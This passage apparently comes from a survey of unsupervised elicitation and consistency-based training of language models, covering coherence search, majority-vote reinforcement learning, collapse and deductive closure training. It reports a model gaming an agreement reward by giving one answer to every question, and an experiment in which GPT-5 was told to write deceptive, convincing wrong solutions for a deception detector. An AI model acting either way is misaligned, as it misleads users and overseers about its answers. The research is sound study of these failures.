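The main theorem shows that a worst-case lower limit on accuracy is highest when the probabilities come from the model that best approximates the process that produced the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best approximation available. They point out that raising this limit doesn't make a method the most accurate in practice, and they did not compare coherence with other penalties.

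ICM uses no known answers, so the theorem doesn't directly explain its success. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining takes the place of known answers. On this view, maximising coherence alone gives roughly the same result as the method in the theorem, if the number of unlabelled questions is about right. They give an informal argument for this, which they say is not a proof.

They also respond to the objection that the search might find a coherent set of falsehoods, arguing that most such sets contradict much of what the model has read, so the model should give them a low probability. This defence requires that the true answers, taken as a set, be more probable than an average set of answers drawn from the model. Otherwise, Qiu and colleagues expect that the search may settle on coherent falsehoods. Popular misconceptions give reason to doubt this condition, because the training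 text supports them.

### Searching for coherent answers

The main experiment used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 100 problems from GSM8K. In each of 40 rounds, the software put 25 of the model's current answers, chosen at random, into the prompt as examples, and the model answered the other 75 problems again. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%.

The average of each run's best round was higher still, at 45.9%. Much of the difference could be luck, because the best of 40 noisy results overstates accuracy, though the search might also have gone too far after finding better answers. In a repeat of the experiment, average accuracy barely declined, from a peak of 45.7% to 44.9% at the end. The average of each run's best round was 56.2%, more than ten points above that peak, but identifying those rounds requires an answer key.

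The repeat also included 200 problems that were not used in the search. Accuracy on these rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, so the improvement was not limited to the problems in the search. Meta, which developed the model, reports 44.4% on GSM8K with a different prompt, which suggests that the search mostly recovered an ability the model already had.

Qiu and colleagues did see other signs of over-optimisation, in which coherence rises while the answers get worse. In early runs, the search occasionally collapsed onto a narrow set of answers. They reduced this by drawing about half of the new answers from the model's initial context instead of its latest examples. After many rounds, the text sometimes became unnatural.

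In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 science questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". A uniform style makes answers easier to predict from one another without making them more accurate. The researchers chose this example because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other tests gave less consistent results.

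Another experiment used coherence to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest and deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. The deceptive solutions were meant to be wrong but convincing. A much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it read them one at a time. The researchers then measured how much more probable the solutions in a group became when the model read them together. This increase was larger for the honest solutions.

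Qiu and colleagues explain that a deceptive solution has to avoid true statements that would expose it, which makes it fit badly with related work. They also equate plausibility across many related contexts with truthfulness. The experiment doesn't establish that, because GPT-5 was instructed to deceive and nothing pushed it to make its errors fit together. Wrong solutions that share a misconception could support one another.

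### Features more salient than truth

Most of these datasets have three convenient properties. No feature is more salient than truth, about as many statements are true as false, and every question has an answer. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments that removed each property in turn. The experiments used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, and also tested probes, including ones trained by Contrast-Consistent Search.

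The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describes a test in which Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the better of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The prompt added that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most scores by less than five points, and changing its tense changed most by less than two. The professor's opinion was probably more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

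Logical rules don't exclude labels that follow the professor, because the professor agrees with exactly one solution in each pair. These labels are also easy to predict from one another once the model detects the pattern.

Naming the desired concept in the prompt did not solve the problem either. The researchers used political statements labelled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, almost every method still gave labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. The exception was a group of methods that combined many probes found by principal component analysis. In real use, nobody would have the separate labels that revealed this failure.

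Unbalanced data had a less predictable effect. Probes from Contrast-Consistent Search and principal component analysis did much worse than with a balanced set when every solution in the training set was correct, but as well or better when every solution was incorrect. The second result is surprising because, if all the solutions are wrong, every text that ends in "True" is false and every text that ends in "False" is true. Subtracting each group's average activations should therefore remove the information about truth along with the information about the final word.

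To test unanswerable questions, the researchers mixed mathematics with political claims about what people ought to do, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the political claims. The researchers measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of claim in the same way, and close to 100% if it gives all the political claims intermediate scores. No method without labels for these questions reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics.

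Some of the methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping instead ended up labelling every politically liberal answer as correct, according to Canavan and colleagues. Those labels follow a single idea that the model can easily recognise, so they fit together well even though the questions have no factual answer.

The researchers tried two remedies, combining many probes and training partly on number comparison, an easy task with known answers. Both helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably. Normalising each cluster of activations separately had reduced the influence of random words in earlier experiments, but it made little difference to the influence of the professor.

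## Training a model to be consistent

Developers can train a model to raise its consistency score without an answer key. But the score rises whether training corrects an error or makes the model's other answers agree with it, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately. To train for consistency, they have mainly either rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer or trained it on logically related statements.

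### Preferring the majority answer

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turned majority votes into training data. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. The model samples eight responses to each mathematics problem.
2. The software picks one response with the most common answer and one with the least common answer. In the first round, it skips problems on which the leading answer has less than half of the votes.
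3. Training makes the first response more probable relative to the second. A pair counts for more if the gap in votes is larger, so answers with six votes and one vote out of eight give a weight of 5/8.

Two rounds of training raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on GSM8K from 41.2% to 63.9%, compared with 64.3% for training with the answer key. On MATH, a set of harder problems, accuracy rose from 14.5% to 19.7%, compared with 20.3% with the answer key. The researchers still used some problems with known answers to choose the voting threshold and decide which version of the model to keep.

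The leading answer's share of the votes grew with each round. In the second round, single answers became more accurate, but the majority answer's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the vote to set rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. They trained models on the test questions, without the answers. The model samples 64 responses to a question, and the most common answer serves as the label. Responses that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. After each update, the model's new responses determine the next labels.

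Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to be consistent raised its accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but lowered it from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA Diamond. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) measured an average gain of 20.4 percentage points from this kind of training across 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics, because the untrained model may often have failed to finish within the length limit. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium ones. Training on the easiest problems raised its score on them to 71.2% and made its responses 73% shorter. But the model did more than learn to repeat its original majority answers. On another benchmark, its single answers after training were more than 20 points more accurate than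 its majority answers before training.

A wrong label does less harm when the wrong answers are scattered, that is, when the collision index is low. Suppose ten samples contain the right answer once, one wrong answer twice and seven other wrong answers once each. The repeated wrong answer becomes the label, so its two samples wrongly get a reward of 1 and the right answer wrongly gets 0, but the other seven samples correctly get 0. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues think this partly explains why the method works on hard problems. However, the only answer rewarded in the example is wrong, so the model may not be learning the right answer to a problem even when most of its rewards are correct.

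### When most samples share an error

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and various others 10% of the time. With 64 samples, the wrong answer wins the vote in more than 99% of cases. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for what happens next. If the majority answer has probability p, an ideal update changes it to

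p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, three updates raise the wrong answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97, while the right answer's falls from 0.30 to 0.15, 0.06 and 0.02. A real training step goes only part of the way, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning and every update makes it more probable.

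Sampling more answers for the vote would not prevent this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that more samples make the label more stable but cannot correct it if the model's most probable answer is wrong.

This training also weakens consistency as a sign of truth. If the model learns to repeat every answer, right or wrong, a repeated answer is no more credible than a single one. The model may have become more accurate overall, but asking it the same question again no longer helps a user find its remaining errors.

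### Collapse

Training a model to be consistent can raise its accuracy at first and then, if continued, destroy it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority answer among 32 samples and tested it on separate competition problems. On two of three training sets, its best accuracy was about the same as with training on known answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 difficult problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

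A model that gives one answer to every question earns the highest possible reward, because all its samples agree. Asking related questions would expose this particular failure, since a problem and a version of it with different figures cannot have the same answer. Qiu and colleagues saw answers narrow in a similar way when they searched for coherence without changing the model's parameters.

He et al. tried to find settings that avoid collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same set with five kinds of reward, including majority agreement and the model's own confidence, and varied the temperature, the number of samples and other settings. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

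Training for consistency is safer on small sets of questions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its samples came to agree on a single answer for nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training effectively stops once all the samples for each problem agree. With thousands of new problems, the model keeps receiving rewards for becoming more consistent, and it may be easier to learn to give the same answer to every problem than to learn to solve them.

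### Losses hidden by the average

A model can get worse at individual problems while its average accuracy rises. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem through training with three models. On two benchmarks, it classified 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the figures were 53.8% and 0.2%, although average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Many of the declines must therefore have been small, or larger gains on problems in other categories must have outweighed them.

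In a related test, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence instead of agreement. Its most probable answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. But when they trained it on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it learned to solve two other problems correctly. Training can therefore reinforce an error on one question and still improve answers on others.

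### Deductive closure training

The second approach uses links between different statements. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had a model write its own training data:

1. The model writes some initial claims, or the researchers supply them.
2. For each claim, the model writes statements that follow from it and statements that contradict it.
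3. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. The software finds the most probable set of true and false labels that breaks none of these links.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "country music originated in the United Kingdom", 0.3 to the implied statement that the UK is famous for country music, and 0.9 to a contradicting statement that country music began in the American South. Accepting the first claim means accepting the second and rejecting the third, and this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. Rejecting the first two and accepting the third has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252, so the software labels the original claim false. Internal Coherence Maximization also fine-tunes a model on labels that fit together, but it starts from a given set of statements.

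On CREAK, a set of factual claims, this method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 71.7% to 83.5% without any supplied facts. Leaving out step 4 lowered accuracy to 77.5%, so choosing consistent labels helped.

The researchers prove that a simplified version works under two conditions. The first is that the model's initial answers are right at least a certain fraction of the time, say 80%. The second is that seeing a right answer to a related question multiplies the model's chance of answering a new question correctly by at least 1/0.8 = 1.25, for example from 40% to 50%. Then, even if wrong initial answers never lead to a right one, the trained model is still right at least 0.8 × 50% = 40% of the time. Both conditions can fail on a subject about which the model has many misconceptions.

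### Fewer contradictions without more correct answers

Akyürek and colleagues also measured contradictions and accuracy on 250 pairs of similar claims, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. The table shows how the model judged the pairs, in percent. The last two columns follow from the paper's figures for overall accuracy.

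| Training data | Accepts only the true claim | Accepts both | Rejects both | Accepts only the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 34.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Initial claims | 47.6 | 20.4 | 28.8 | 3.2 |
| Initial claims and contradictions | 47.6 | 12.0 | 36.8 | 3.6 |
| Initial claims, contradictions and implications | 49.6 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 3.6 |

All three kinds of training made the model more accurate and less contradictory. But adding contradictions to the initial claims did not increase the share of pairs the model judged correctly. It accepted both claims in 12.0% of pairs, down from 20.4%, but rejected both more often. Rejecting both is logically consistent, since two claims about which country Zendaya grew up in could both be false, but one of the two answers is still wrong.

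### Effects on facts outside the training data

Deductive closure training can teach a model consequences that ordinary fine-tuning misses. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", Llama-2-7B could name the child from the parent only 2.2% of the time. Deductive closure training raised this to 48.3%, but lowered accuracy at naming the parent from the child from 95.3% to 87.9%. Gains were smaller for statements linking people to descriptions. For example, accuracy on one kind of reversed question rose from 3.0% to 15.7%.

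The method spreads false facts in the same way. In another test, Akyürek and colleagues taught the model ten invented changes to the world and asked questions whose answers depended on them. The model gave the implied answer 0.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% of the time after the best version of deductive closure training. With 1,000 changes, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. The researchers warn that people could use the technique to make a model better at producing consistent misinformation.

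### Logical losses

A rule can also enter training directly, as a penalty. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines such a penalty, up to a constant factor, as

L = −ln(total probability of all combinations of answers that obey the rule)

This treats the answers as independent. The model from the earlier example gives a probability of 0.90 to "a whale is a fish", 0.95 to "fish have gills" and 0.30 to "a whale has gills". The forbidden combination is accepting the first two statements and rejecting the third, so the loss is −ln(1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70) ≈ 0.91. If training corrects the misconception by lowering the first probability to 0.01, the loss falls to about 0.007. If training instead raises the third probability to 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.009, but the model now gives a high probability to the false statement that whales have gills. The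 two losses are almost equal, and training tends to move the least certain answer most, which here is the model's correct answer that whales don't have gills.

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) applied a loss of this kind to language models, using supplied facts and rules. Training with this loss improved factual accuracy and consistency, especially on facts outside the training data. The supplied facts make the wrong repair less likely, because training also penalises the model for denying them.

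Useless forecasts can be perfectly coherent, so a reward for coherent probabilities, such as one based on Andrews and Sarkar's guaranteed profit, would have the same weakness as a rule without facts. Yuan and colleagues trained a forecasting model to be coherent but avoided this problem by also training it on known outcomes.

### Training a model to check itself

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to question their own factual answers and abstain if the check fails. Their method, VeriFY, builds each training example as follows:

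1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A stronger model writes a question to test that answer, for example by rewording the original or asking about something the answer implies.
3. The first model answers the test question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It then answers the original question again, with the test question and reply in view.
5. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. The example ends with the answer if they do and with an abstention if they don't.

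The researchers then use the answer key to keep only the examples in which a right answer passed the check or a wrong one failed it. The training data therefore contains no wrong answers that passed the check, even though these are the errors that self-questioning cannot catch. In the version described here, training also skips any step that contains a false answer, so that the model learns how to check without learning the mistake.

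The results varied by model. For every 100 new trivia questions, Gemma-2-9B gave 12.3 fewer wrong answers and 2.7 fewer right ones. Llama-3.1-8B gave 4.7 fewer wrong answers but also 4.9 fewer right ones. For comparison, when Llama instead abstained whenever repeated samples disagreed, it gave only 2.1 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 21.5 fewer right ones.

### Ways to keep the training useful

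The simplest protection against collapse is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at about the same time. With so few problems, the measured accuracy could be off by around seven percentage points, so it can reveal a collapse but may miss a slow decline.

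Two of their other remedies need no known answers. One was to use the original model's majority answers as fixed labels, so that a model drifting towards one answer could not change its own labels. Training was much more stable than when the labels were updated, and about as accurate. The other was to train only on the one-third of problems with the largest majorities. Three passes through these problems caused no collapse, and the final accuracy was comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with known answers. Both remedies still reinforce any error that was already common among the original model's answers.

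Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to a problem changes. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the majority was changing often, but only 3.3% after the majority had settled. Their method reduces the reward while the majority is unstable and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips many updates on problems where the majority has settled on one answer after competition from others. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 29.2%, compared with 24.1% for ordinary majority rewards.

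Preserving minority answers during training does not make them the most probable. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove that a bonus for variety that treats all answers alike cannot change which answer is most probable. In their experiment on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right, but it lowered the accuracy of single answers. The extra variety is useful only if some method other than voting can identify the right sample.

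*Co-rewarding* (2025) makes training more stable by using a different source of agreement. It takes the reward partly from a second view of the data and separates it from the current model, but a misconception that appears in both views would remain.

Known answers can directly correct a wrong majority vote. Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B using the answer key where they had one and votes on extra problems written by a model. It reached 66.6% on GSM8K, compared with 64.3% when trained with the key alone.
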